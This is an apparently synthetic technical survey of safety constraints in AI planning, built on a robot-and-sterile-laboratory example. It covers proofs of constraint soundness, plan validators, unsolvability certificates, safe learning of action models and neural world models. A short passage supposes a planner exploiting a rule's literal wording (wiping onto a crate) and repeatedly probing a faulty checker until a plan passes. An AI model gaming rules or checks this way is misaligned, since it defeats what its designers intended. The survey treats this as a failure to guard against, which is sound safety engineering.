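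Their do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if every harm present at the end would remain no matter which of its actions the agent skipped. Pulling the lever fails this test, while doing nothing always passes. Their stricter Asimovian principle forbids any harm at the end that some other plan would have avoided. It permits nothing in the trolley case, since each choice leads to a death that the other would have prevented.

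The do-no-harm principle is hard to check. If a dirty robot enters the laboratory twice, skipping either visit would still leave the floor dirty, so a check that removes one action at a time finds no action responsible. The checker has to consider combinations of actions, and a plan of thirty actions has more than a billion of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. One suitable combination is enough to show that a plan is impermissible, but no known method can rule out all combinations in polynomial time. Checking an `always` rule takes one pass through the trajectory, while checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

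This do-no-harm principle also catches a case that `dont-disturb` misses, where the plan ends in a violation that was present at the start. A robot that starts dirty in B, leaves, and ends its plan dirty in B again violates the principle, because the harm would be absent if it had not returned. But the principle does not cover harm that the plan repairs before the end. To cover that, the modeller has to add a fact that stays true once the harm has happened.

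### The description of the world affects the count

Suppose the model includes dirt on the laboratory floor, and someone has locked the door between E and C. The robot must now go through B, either dirty or after washing. The number of fluent side effects depends on how the modeller describes the dirt:

| Fluents for dirt | Through B dirty | Wash first |
|---|---|---|
| one for the robot, one for the floor | 2 | 2 |
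| "dirty" and "clean" for the robot, one for the floor | 2 | 3 |
| one for the robot, one for each of the four floor tiles it crosses | 5 | 2 |

Each number includes 1 because the robot is no longer in A. The same events occur in every row, but a planner that preserves fluents is indifferent in the first row, dirties the laboratory in the second, and washes the robot in the third. Pozanco and colleagues give a similar example, in which a truck that ends up somewhere new counts as two changes because it has left one place and arrived at another.

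Weights can correct for such differences if the modeller notices them. They can't help if the model has no fluent for the floor, since no measure of side effects can then count the dirt. Klassen and McIlraith similarly note that if the goal does not mention a vase, the model may well have no way to represent that the vase is broken. Even an agent that can represent a change may not know that it is bad. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that may see the scratch it has made on a wall but not try to avoid making another.

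## Why a stated constraint holds in a closed domain

Counting side effects gives no guarantee about any particular harm. A hard constraint does, if the modeller can name the harm and the model is right. The sterile-room rule keeps dirt out of the laboratory provided that seven premises are true:

1. The rule, as written, means what its author intended.
2. The vocabulary can express the harm.
3. The initial state in the model matches the real one.
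4. The action model is correct. When an action's precondition holds, the action works, and it has exactly the effects that the model lists.
5. Nothing else changes the world.
6. The executor, the program that makes the robot act, carries out the plan in order and can do only the listed actions.
7. The planner is sound, meaning that it returns only plans that are valid in the model, or a sound checker rejects the others.

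A domain is closed if its model lists every relevant fluent, action and effect, and nothing else happens in it. Premises 2, 4, 5 and 6 therefore hold in a closed domain by definition. The other three premises depend on the rule's author, on whoever observed the initial state, and on the software.

To prove that the rule holds, let s₀, …, sₙ be the states the model predicts. Let r₀, …, rₙ be the sets of fluents that are actually true before the first action and after each action.

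- At the start, r₀ = s₀ by premise 3.
- Suppose rᵢ = sᵢ. The plan is valid (7), so the next action's precondition holds in sᵢ and therefore in the world. The robot takes that action and no other (6), the action has exactly its listed effects (4), and nothing else intervenes (5). So rᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ₊₁.

By induction, the real trajectory is the same as the predicted one, which satisfies the rule (7). The rule captures the harm its author had in mind (1 and 2), so that harm does not occur.

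### Rules that are too strict or too lax

People usually notice quickly when a rule is too strict. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries are eaten. *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy 1996) uses Amarel's notation, in which three digits give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The trip begins in 331 and ends in 000.

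Suppose a modeller copies the rule word for word and forbids every state in which a bank has more cannibals than missionaries. The first crossing must then take one of each, leaving two of each on the starting bank, because any other choice puts the cannibals in the majority on one of the banks. If only the missionary rows back, the far bank has one cannibal and no missionaries. If only the cannibal rows back, the starting bank has three cannibals and two missionaries. If both row back, they return to the initial state. The puzzle is unsolvable because the modeller forgot to exempt banks without missionaries. With that exemption, it can be solved in eleven crossings.

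If a rule is too lax, the planner still returns a plan, so there is no warning. Experts can read sample plans and look for any they would object to, but this takes time and can show only that a rule is wrong, not that it is right.

Reading plans helps less when the vocabulary lacks a fluent, because the predicted states omit whatever that fluent would describe. The modeller can add fluents, such as one for dirt on the laboratory floor, but has to think of them first, and each can double the number of states.

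### When the initial state is uncertain

If nobody knows whether the robot is dirty, conformant planning can look for a single sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, turn such problems into classical ones. In their simplest translation, the fluents "known to be dirty" and "known to be clean" replace "dirty", and both are false at the start. Once a compiler has turned the laboratory rule into a precondition, moving into B requires "known to be clean", so the planner has the robot wash first or take the detour.

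This translation is sound but misses plans that depend on reasoning by cases. Suppose A and D both have basins, only one has water, and nobody knows which. A robot that tries both will be clean, but neither attempt alone guarantees this. Palacios and Geffner's full translation adds conditional fluents, such as "known to be clean if A had water at the start". Each attempt makes one of these true, and an added merge action combines them into "known to be clean".

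The full translation can grow exponentially with the problem's conformant width, roughly the number of uncertain facts that the planner has to consider together. This width is bounded in most benchmark domains. In general, though, deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, as Yu and Li (2016) note in *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning*, whereas classical planning is PSPACE-complete. Even checking a given plan becomes hard, because twenty unknown fluents allow about a million initial states. The plans also become more cautious, so a robot may wash when it is already clean.

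### Unlisted preconditions and indirect effects

A car will start only if it has fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring and no potato in the tailpipe. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, divide it into three parts: the vocabulary may be unable to express some preconditions, there may be too many to write down, and checking them all may take too long. Their method addresses only the last two.

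In the building, an unlisted precondition can lead directly to the harm. If someone has shut off the water, washing leaves the robot dirty, but the model records it as clean and the plan sends it into the laboratory. The modeller can list failure as a second outcome of washing and look for a strategy that is safe under every outcome, as Schmalz and Jain do, but this covers only the failures that someone has listed.

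The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that an action changes indirectly. Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts that becomes stuffy when furniture blocks both. If the description of moving a bookcase lists only its new position, the air stays fresh in the model under the frame assumption that unlisted facts don't change. Similarly, a laboratory might stay sterile only while at least one of its doors is closed, although opening a door appears to change only the door.

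A modeller can instead write such laws once and let the planner derive the indirect effects. But a law alone doesn't determine whether it blocks an action or gives the action a further effect. An engine cannot run with a potato blocking its exhaust, so turning the key might do nothing, or it might blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith therefore require the modeller to specify which laws can block each action. Even then, the laws don't predict what happens if someone attempts a blocked action, which a safety engineer would want to know.

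In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1996) regards the assumption that a description contains everything relevant as a rule of inference in puzzles but only a conjecture in life. He suggests that a cautious program could look for further facts before acting on a plan that relies on that assumption.

### Searching a domain model for unsafe plans

Engineers can search a domain model for mistakes before anyone uses it. One method is to ask a planner for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the safety rule. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, do this by negating the rule and adding the result as a trajectory constraint. For the building, the goal stays `(in c)` and the constraint becomes

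```
(sometime (and (in b) (dirty)))
```

The planner finds the route from A to B to C, so the action descriptions alone do not prevent the harm. If `move` had a precondition against entering a sterile room dirty, an exhaustive search would find no such plan.

Including the goal in the check avoids false alarms. In Shrinah and Eder's microwave example, starting the oven with the door open leads to an error. A tool that checks the model without the goal reports this as a fault, but a planner given the goal of heating food would never return that sequence, because it does not produce heat. Designers who try to remove such false alarms may restrict the model unnecessarily.

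Each search covers only one initial state and one goal, so checking the building for all ten initial states and five destinations would take fifty searches. The method also assumes that the planner never returns plans with superfluous actions.

More fundamentally, the search uses the same action model as the planner, so it can show that the model permits harm but not that the real basin has no water. Someone has to test the model against the building to find that out.

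### Events and actions outside the plan

Many systems make a new plan when something unexpected happens. Chrpa (2024) points out that this cannot guarantee safety, because the damage may occur before the system can replan.

The modeller can add outside events to the model, as in Chrpa and colleagues' work on moving between safe states. This weakens premise 5 to "nothing happens except the listed events", but planning becomes harder and the planner misses some plans. Their method also assumes that any events between two actions are independent of each other, and that events occur fairly.

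An execution monitor compares the observed fluents with the predicted ones after each action and stops the plan if they differ. In the proof, each matching observation re-establishes rᵢ = sᵢ, so errors cannot accumulate, and premises 4 and 5 have to hold only until the next observation.

If the water is off, a dirt sensor reveals the failure while the robot is still in A. But if a pipe drips on the robot as it enters B, the sensor detects the dirt only once the robot is in the laboratory. Monitoring also requires a reliable sensor for every fluent that matters, and a safe way to stop.

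The executor can also violate the constraint. Suppose the plan sends the robot from A to D, but the door is jammed. The navigation routine might take the only other route, through B, C and E. Because B was not in the plan, no check of the plan could have caught this. Engineers can prevent the routine from rerouting, but the robot will then stop at every jammed door. Alternatively, they can add the rerouting to the model as a possible outcome, but the planner may then have to avoid the move from A to D whenever the robot is dirty.

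### Checking the planner's answer

Planners are complicated programs, and an error in one could let an invalid plan through. A plan validator removes the need to trust the planner by executing the plan step by step in the model and checking each precondition and the final goal. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the best-known validator, also called VAL, which checked several thousand plans at the third International Planning Competition.

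VAL can also check what happens during an action, if the model describes it. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition requiring t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay positive from time 0 to time 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1. A checker that tested only the states before and after the action would miss the violation.

Validators have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL can treat P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same, because the argument names in both spell OAOB when run together. VAL could therefore accept a plan whose precondition was false. None of the competition benchmarks they tried had revealed this bug.

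Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. They proved that the validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL, so it is easier to inspect. The validator runs about as fast as VAL.

The theorem does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files, or the command-line interface. The validator also does not support trajectory constraints, but a user can validate the plan on a compiled problem instead. For an `always` rule, TCORE adds only preconditions, which the validator can handle. Bonassi and colleagues proved their compilation method correct, but the user would still have to trust the program that implements it.

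PDDL is ambiguous in places, so a proof of correctness is always relative to one interpretation of the language. For example, the grammar allows a type to be a subtype of "either" of two others, and validators interpret this differently. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) notes the same ambiguity and extends verified validation to actions with durations.

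Even a perfect validator establishes only premise 7. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal verifier to check a language model's plans for robots. It says that this check does not cover mistakes in translating the task, omissions from the formal model, or failures of perception and physical execution.

### Certificates that no plan exists

Validators cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists, and such reports can be wrong. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) found that a leading planner sometimes falsely reported that no plan of a given length existed. A false report does not break the safety rule, because the robot stays where it is. But its operators may then relax a rule that was not preventing a plan.

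In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017), the planner gives evidence that a task is unsolvable by supplying a trap, a set of states that no action leads out of. If the trap contains the initial state but no goal state, there is no plan.

For the missionaries under the word-for-word rule, the set {331, 220} is such a certificate, because both permitted crossings stay within it and neither state is the goal. The certificate is correct even though the modeller wrote the wrong rule.

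Eriksson and colleagues modified the planner Fast Downward to produce certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable problems with two heuristics:

| | First heuristic (h-max) | Second heuristic (merge-and-shrink) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved unsolvable, no certificate | 212 | 223 |
| Proved unsolvable, with certificate | 136 | 191 |
| Certificate verified | 123 | 155 |

A plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate of solvability. But Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a proof of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the size of the problem, unless NP = PSPACE, which most complexity theorists doubt.

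A related kind of certificate shows that no plan has a cost below a given amount. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce these certificates with modest overhead. For a compiled problem, such a certificate could confirm a minimum plan cost under a safety rule, for example that no plan obeying the laboratory rule has fewer than three actions.

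Certificate checkers can themselves contain bugs. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) describes a serious one in an existing checker, Helve, discovered while building a verified checker in the proof assistant Lean. One of Helve's tests was meant to check whether one set of actions was contained in another. Because of a wrong variable name, it compared the second set with itself and always succeeded. Helve could therefore have accepted certificates of unsolvability for some solvable problems. Nicodemus's checker was unfinished when the thesis appeared, but its repository, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, now has instructions for building and running it.

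### Stronger search, same allowed plans

The induction depends on the plan being valid, not on how the planner found it. The model and the rule determine which plans are allowed before the search begins. A weak planner may miss some of them or run out of time, and a strong one may find the shortest, but neither can produce a plan that causes the harm if all seven premises hold. If a sound checker accepts the plan, this guarantee holds even when the plan comes from someone who wants to contaminate the laboratory.

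A preference, unlike a constraint, does not guarantee that a plan satisfies the rule. With the earlier penalty of 0.5, the first plan a planner finds may happen to satisfy it, but an optimal plan always violates it.

McCarthy imagines giving the missionary puzzle to an "inventive dunce" who proposes crossing by a bridge, then by helicopter, then on a winged horse, because the puzzle does not exclude them. A planner that searches Amarel's model can't propose any of these, however much computing power it has, because the model has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states and its only action is crossing by boat.

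Within the model, however, a planner can exploit the exact wording of a rule. Suppose the robot can wipe itself on the canvas cover of its crate, which makes the robot clean and the crate dirty. Washing takes 30 minutes, each move takes 5, and wiping takes 1. The robot starts dirty in A, and the rule still forbids only a dirty robot in B:

| Plan | Minutes | Obeys the rule as written | Dirt in the laboratory |
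|---|---|---|---|
| wash, then A to B to C | 40 | yes | no |
| A to D to E to C | 15 | yes | no |
| wipe, then A to B to C | 11 | yes | yes, on the crate |

A planner that picks one of these plans at random brings dirt into the laboratory one time in three, and one that guarantees the fastest plan brings it in every time. Both planners are sound, and the action model is correct. The fault is in premise 1, because the rule mentions only the robot when its author meant it to cover anything that enters. If the model had no fluent for a dirty crate, the fault would be in premise 2.

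A better planner is more likely to find a loophole when the loophole scores better on the planner's objective than every plan the author would accept. I expect this to be common, because safety rules usually worsen the best available score and a loophole avoids part of that loss. Here, the objective is time. The direct route takes 10 minutes, the rule was meant to increase the time to 15, and wiping reduces it to 11. Once the modeller extends the rule to dirty crates, the fastest allowed plan is the 15-minute detour, however good the planner is.

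Strong planners are also useful for testing, because running one on many tasks before deployment can expose loopholes that a weaker planner would miss. A planner can exploit a faulty checker in the same way. If it keeps submitting plans until one passes, it may eventually find one that the checker should have rejected.

### A missing precondition that every check accepts

Suppose the modeller leaves `(in ?r)` out of the washing action:

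```
(:action wash
  :parameters (?r - room)
  :precondition (basin ?r)
  :effect (not (dirty)))
```

Because A has a basin, the model now allows the robot to use `(wash a)` from any room. The original delivery from A to C does not reveal the mistake, since its two shortest valid plans are unchanged.

The next task starts with a dirty robot in C that has to reach B. With the correct model, the shortest valid plan has five actions: C to E to D to A, wash, and A to B. With the faulty one, it has two:

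| | At the start | After `(wash a)` | After `(move c b)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | in C, dirty | in C, clean | in B, clean |
| In the building | in C, dirty | in C, dirty | in B, dirty |

The robot runs its brushes in C, where there is no water, and then rolls into the laboratory. The file has no syntax or type errors. The predicted trajectory satisfies the `always` rule, and a formally verified validator would accept the plan on the compiled problem. A search of the same compiled problem for plans that break the rule finds none.

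Many modelling errors are easy to notice. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes well-formed files, generated by language models, that have no solution because objects are missing, predicates are misused or initial facts are incomplete. The error considered here instead makes the task easier, and a planner seeking the shortest plan will always exploit it.

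A dirt sensor would catch the mistake before the robot left C. So would a model checker, if someone gave it the additional rule that dirt can disappear only in A:

G((dirty ∧ X ¬dirty) → in A)

But a modeller who thought of that rule would probably have remembered the precondition.

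## Learned action models with a fixed vocabulary

The faulty washing action lacked a precondition, so the model let the robot wash in a room without water. A program that learns action models from recorded runs can avoid such mistakes by treating every possible precondition as real until a run refutes it. Stern and Juba (2017) developed this idea in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* for settings where no action may fail, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body.

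The learning program receives the fluents, the action names, and records of successfully executed plans, with the complete state before and after each action. It has to infer each action's preconditions and effects from these. So the only premise behind a hard constraint that is in question is that the action model is correct.

### What makes a learned model safe

Let M be the learned action model and M\* the real one. M is safe if, for every state *s* and every action *a* that M allows in *s*,

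- M\* also allows *a* in *s*, and
- both models predict the same next state.

A safe model may forbid actions that would work, but every action it allows works as predicted. "Safe" refers only to these predictions, so a model can be safe even if it allows a dirty robot to roll into the laboratory, as long as it predicts the result correctly. Someone still has to write the rule that forbids the robot from entering.

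A learned action model can agree with all the records and still be inadequate. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives the example of a model with correct effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with every successful run, because no action fails in those runs. Many earlier learning programs guarantee only this kind of consistency.

### Learning to wash

Suppose a record shows that the robot took action *a* in state *s* and ended up in state *s′*. Three rules follow, where a literal is a fluent or its negation:

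1. A literal that is false in *s* is not a precondition of *a*.
2. A literal that is false in *s′* is not an effect of *a*.
3. A literal that is false in *s* and true in *s′* is an effect of *a*.

Safe action model (SAM) learning starts with every literal as a precondition and no effects. It then goes through the records, deleting preconditions by rule 1 and adding effects by rule 3. It does not need rule 2 because the list of effects starts empty.

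For an example, add an irrelevant fluent, `light-on`, to the building. Leaving aside doors and sterility, the program learns the action `wash ?r` as follows:

| | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before any record | `in ?r`, `basin ?r`, `dirty`, `light-on`, and the negations of all four | none |
| A dirty robot washes in A with the light on | `in ?r`, `basin ?r`, `dirty`, `light-on` | not `dirty` |
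| A dirty robot washes in A with the light off | `in ?r`, `basin ?r`, `dirty` | not `dirty` |

At first the robot can never wash, since no state satisfies both a literal and its negation. The first record removes the four negations, and the second removes the precondition about the light. The superfluous precondition `dirty` remains, and only a record of a clean robot washing would remove it. No correct record removes `in ?r`, the precondition that the modeller forgot, because the robot never succeeds in washing at a basin in another room.

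SAM can miss an effect, but only where this does no harm. Suppose washing triggers a sensor that switches on the light. If the light was already on in every record of washing, the learned model omits this effect. But it still has `light-on` as a precondition, so it allows washing only where the missing effect would change nothing. If SAM is given a record of washing that starts with the light off, it removes the precondition and adds the effect at the same time.

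Juba and colleagues also prove that SAM's model is no more restrictive than safety requires. If another model is guaranteed to be safe given the same records, SAM's model allows every plan that the other model allows.

The 2017 method learned each concrete action separately, so it would need examples of all ten moves in the building. The 2021 method learns one description of `move` for all rooms, so a move from A to D also provides evidence about moving from D to E. Its basic form requires each parameter of an action to stand for a different object.

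### Why a trajectory constraint carries over

The earlier proof about hard constraints extends to learned models from the definition of a safe model alone. The induction uses the action model only to get from one state to the next, and a safe model supports this step because every action it allows is really possible and has the predicted result. The real trajectory of a valid plan is therefore the same as the predicted one and satisfies the same constraints. This holds for any constraint whose fluents are in the vocabulary, including "always", "sometime" and rules in LTLf. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) make the same point informally in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, where they explain that they call such models safe because ordinary safety rules enforced during planning carry over to execution.

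The other premises must still hold. In particular, the vocabulary must contain every fluent that the real actions depend on and every fluent in the rule.

### How many runs are enough

The safety guarantee holds for any number of correct records. With none, the model contains no actions and allows nothing. More records make the model more useful, and Juba and colleagues calculate how many are enough. Suppose solvable tasks come at random from some fixed distribution, and each recorded run solves one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model fails on at most a fraction ε of such tasks if the number of runs *m* satisfies

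*m* ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · Σ ∏ₜ arity(A, t)^arity(F, t) + ln(1/δ)).

The sum runs over all pairs of an action A and a predicate F, and the product runs over the object types *t*. The arity is the number of parameters of that type. Each product counts the ways to fill the predicate's places with the action's parameters. For example, `door` has two places and `move` has two room parameters, so there are 2² = 4 ways.

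In the building, `in`, `basin` and `sterile` each contribute 2 for `move` and 1 for `wash`, `door` contributes 4 and 1, and `dirty` and `light-on` each contribute 1 and 1. The sum is 18. For ε = δ = 5%, this gives

*m* ≥ 20 · (2.197 · 18 + 2.996) ≈ 851 runs.

The number of rooms does not matter. Juba and colleagues' own example, a small delivery domain with three actions, needs 324 runs.

The formula contains ln 3 because each of these literals can appear in a list of preconditions or effects positively, negatively or not at all. With 18 literals for preconditions and 18 for effects, there are 3³⁶ possible models. A model that would fail on more than a fraction ε of tasks shows no failure in *m* random runs with probability at most e^(−ε*m*), and the formula makes *m* large enough that it is unlikely for any such model to do so.

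In practice, far fewer runs may be enough. Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the planning competitions. It recovered the real action model from a single run in eleven of them and from two runs in the twelfth, Parking. On the largest floor-painting problem, SAM needed 16 recorded actions, while FAMA, a learning program without a safety guarantee, needed 52.

These domains are easy to learn, though. Aineto and Scala found that the original versions of four competition domains yielded no new kinds of observation after the second problem, and they added parameters to make learning harder. Juba and colleagues also stopped each test when the learned model matched the real one, which is possible only when the real model is available.

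### Solvable tasks without a plan

Suppose the operators have always sent the robot through D and E, so no record shows it in B. The learned `move` action then has the unnecessary precondition that neither room is sterile. Every task that ends in the laboratory is unsolvable in this model, even for a clean robot.

One record of a clean robot entering B removes the restriction on entering. If other records show a dirty robot moving between ordinary rooms, the model also allows a dirty robot to enter B. SAM can infer this without any record of a contaminated laboratory because it assumes that preconditions are plain lists of literals. The planner then needs the sterile-room rule to keep the dirty robot out.

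A report that no plan exists is therefore weaker evidence than before. A correct certificate of unsolvability proves only that the learned problem has no plan. Stern and Juba calculate how often the real task is solvable after such a report. If a fraction μ of all tasks is solvable and the model fails on a fraction ε of those, the answer is

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

With μ = 90% and ε = 5%, this is 0.045/0.145, or 31%. Nearly a third of the tasks reported as impossible would be possible. To reduce this to 5%, ε has to fall to about 0.6%, which takes some 7,300 runs in the building. (Stern and Juba's formula for ε has a sign error, which makes it slightly stricter than necessary.)

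Before operators relax a rule because the planner found no plan, they should find out whether the rule is really what prevents one.

### A second, optimistic model

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, present VSLAM, a program that keeps track of all action models that fit the records and derives two models from them. The sound model is the same cautious model that SAM learns. The complete model allows every transition that the records do not rule out, and may list several possible results for one action.

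If the sound model has a plan that obeys the rule, the robot can carry it out. If the complete model has no such plan, the task is impossible under that rule. If only the complete model has one, the records are not enough to tell whether the task is possible, and someone has to collect more.

VSLAM also learns from failed attempts. After the two records above, the cautious preconditions of `wash ?r` are `in ?r`, `basin ?r` and `dirty`. Suppose a dirty robot in C now tries to use the basin in A and fails. Only `in ?r` was false, so it must be a real precondition. Logging this one failure could have revealed the modeller's mistake. If the robot also tries to wash in C and fails because there is no basin, this confirms `basin ?r`. Once a clean robot has washed in A, VSLAM drops `dirty`, and the sound and complete models allow exactly the same transitions. The program has then found the action's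 real behaviour and can stop without checking the true model.

Failures sometimes have worse consequences than this, and Stern and Juba excluded them because their robots could not risk any. In tests on the four modified domains, the complete model generally classified transitions better early on, but the sound model overtook it as records accumulated.

VSLAM can also detect some violations of its assumptions. For example, if the water is off one day, the robot may still be dirty after a wash that is logged as successful. No deterministic model with these fluents fits both this record and the earlier ones, so the set of possible models becomes empty. SAM would not detect the conflict, because it never deletes an effect, and its model would still predict that washing always works.

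### Numbers and conditional effects

Preconditions can involve quantities, such as a minimum battery charge. If the conditions are linear and the robot has moved successfully with charges of 40 and 80, it can also move with 60, because linear conditions that hold at two points hold everywhere between them. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, a safe learner for such domains. With *n* numeric variables, N-SAM needs at least *n* + 1 suitably independent observations of an action before it allows that action in any state. An improved version, N-SAM\*, allows an action in at least some states after a single observation. Both guarantees assume no rounding errors in the calculations.

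Conditional effects are harder to learn. For example, a medicine might cure every patient but cause an allergic reaction in those with a rare blood type. The 2024 work on conditional effects proves that learning a useful safe model may take exponentially many records. Limiting the number of literals in a condition in advance makes the problem tractable, but the guarantee then depends on that limit being correct.

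### Gaps and errors in the records

SAM assumes that actions are deterministic, that the records include the correct value of every fluent, and that the building still works as it did during the runs.

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) relaxes the second assumption. Its simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, deletes a precondition only if the record shows the fluent both before and after the action. If a log shows the light off before a wash but has no reading afterwards, `light-on` can't be a precondition, but the wash may have switched the light on, so PI-SAM keeps the precondition to avoid a wrong prediction. If each value is missing half the time at random, a record contains both readings a quarter of the time, and the bound on the number of runs quadruples. If a fluent is always hidden, no useful safe model is possible, because any action might depend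 on it.

Their stronger algorithm, EPI-SAM, turns the remaining uncertainty into a conformant planning problem. Suppose the robot cleans itself by scrubbing and then rinsing, but the log records whether it is dirty only before scrubbing and after rinsing. EPI-SAM can infer that at least one of the two actions cleans the robot, so a plan that includes both will leave it clean. But EPI-SAM guarantees only that the plan reaches the goal. If the robot scrubs in A, crosses the laboratory in B and rinses in C, it may still be dirty in the laboratory. To prevent this, the conformant problem would have to include the constraint, and the planner would have to check it for every possible action model.

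Wrong readings are more dangerous than missing ones. If the location sensor reports that the robot is in C when it is washing in A, rule 1 deletes `in ?r` from the preconditions, so a single wrong reading recreates the modeller's mistake.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, handle noise by lowering the score of a hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction instead of eliminating it. Their program, OHCAM, prefers to try actions on which the leading hypotheses differ. After 100 actions, its models solved at least 96% of the test tasks in five of six domains and 70% in the sixth. The safe learner for conditional effects did as well in two domains, but solved 10% in one and none in another because its preconditions were still too restrictive. On a real robot arm with about 5% noise, OHCAM's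 models solved all fifteen tasks after 250 actions. The safe learner did not handle the noise, and its model yielded no plans in one of the two settings.

However, OHCAM returns the most probable model, which may lack a precondition that matters for a rule. Juba and colleagues expect a safe learner could handle random noise with known error rates, but its model would then be safe only with high probability. For actions with random results, Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, guarantee a success rate at worst slightly below that of the recorded runs. This is much weaker than guaranteeing that a dirty robot never enters B.

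Recent work also learns from camera images, where even the symbols are uncertain. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) describes a system that predicts states, actions and the action model together, without action labels. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the symbolic states as hidden and looks for the model that makes the images most likely. With either method, a misread image can cause the same problem as the faulty location sensor.

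Uncertain symbols also matter when the robot uses the model. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a planner that checks its plan only against the most likely state has a 30% chance of taking an action whose preconditions it has not verified if that state has a probability of 70%. Checking the plan against a set of states with a total probability of 95% reduces this chance to 5%. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a planner with safety checks took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with sound observations, even when its plans were faulty. Once the error setting for observations rose to 0.05, 2 of 1,000 trials contained a hazardous action, and at 0.1 there were 4.

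### Domain files written by language models

An engineer can also have a language model write the domain file from an ordinary description. This requires no recorded runs, and the file may include preconditions that nobody mentioned, such as running water. But its errors may not be on the cautious side. With correct records, SAM can err only by keeping too many preconditions, whereas a generated file can omit a precondition or an effect such as the coal dust in D.

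Like the modeller's mistake with washing, an omitted precondition makes tasks easier instead of unsolvable, so it can improve a score that counts how many files produce a plan.

High accuracy on individual preconditions and effects does not guarantee safe plans either. Suppose a domain has thirty of them and a language model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole file is then correct with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Some errors in the other 26% will be harmless, but others will let the planner skip necessary steps. In SAM's theorem, an ε of 5% means that one solvable task in twenty gets no plan, whereas an error in a generated file can produce a plan that satisfies the laboratory rule in the model but breaks it in practice.

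Records of successful runs can expose some of these errors. If the robot washed successfully with the light off, a generated precondition `light-on` is wrong. But successful runs cannot reveal an omitted precondition, because even a model without any preconditions fits them all.

The engineer can still use both models by having the planner find a plan using the generated file, then checking both the plan and the rule in a safe model learned from records. If the plan passes and SAM's assumptions hold, the robot will obey the rule even if the generated file contains errors. If the plan fails, the check identifies the first step that the records do not support, and the engineer can test that step under supervision before letting the robot take it alone.

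## Constraints on planners with neural world models

The planners discussed so far all have named fluents that rules can refer to, even when a program has to infer the fluents' values from camera images. A neural world model has no named fluents and instead describes each situation with a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from images and other sensor readings. One model discussed below uses 192 numbers, none of which has to stand for "dirty" or "in room B". A rule against a dirty robot in the laboratory therefore needs another way to identify the forbidden states.

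### Planning without fluents

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) describes the two main parts of a neural world model. An encoder *E* turns the current observation oₜ into a latent state zₜ = *E*(oₜ), and a predictor *f* computes the next latent state from recent latent states and actions. In the simplest case, ẑₜ₊₁ = *f*(zₜ, aₜ), where the hat marks a prediction. Feeding ẑₜ₊₁ back into *f* with the next action gives ẑₜ₊₂, so the model can predict the result of a whole sequence of actions.

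The planner often receives its goal as an image, which it also encodes. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws a few hundred random action sequences and predicts where each one leads. It keeps those that end closest to the goal in latent space, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The robot then carries out all or part of the best sequence and plans again from a new image. *LaLa-World* (2026) traces this approach back to PlaNet (2019). PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, instead uses the predictions to train a policy, a network that chooses each action directly. Sampling covers only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a failed search does not prove that no safe plan exists.

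To enforce "never X", the planner needs a failure classifier, a function ℓ that gives a negative score to latent states that count as X. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains one on images that people or a simulator have labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes the scores of safe images above a small positive margin and those of unsafe images below the negative of that margin. The rule then becomes ℓ(ẑₜ) ≥ 0 for every step *t* of the plan. The states it forbids depend on the labelled examples and on how the network generalizes from them.

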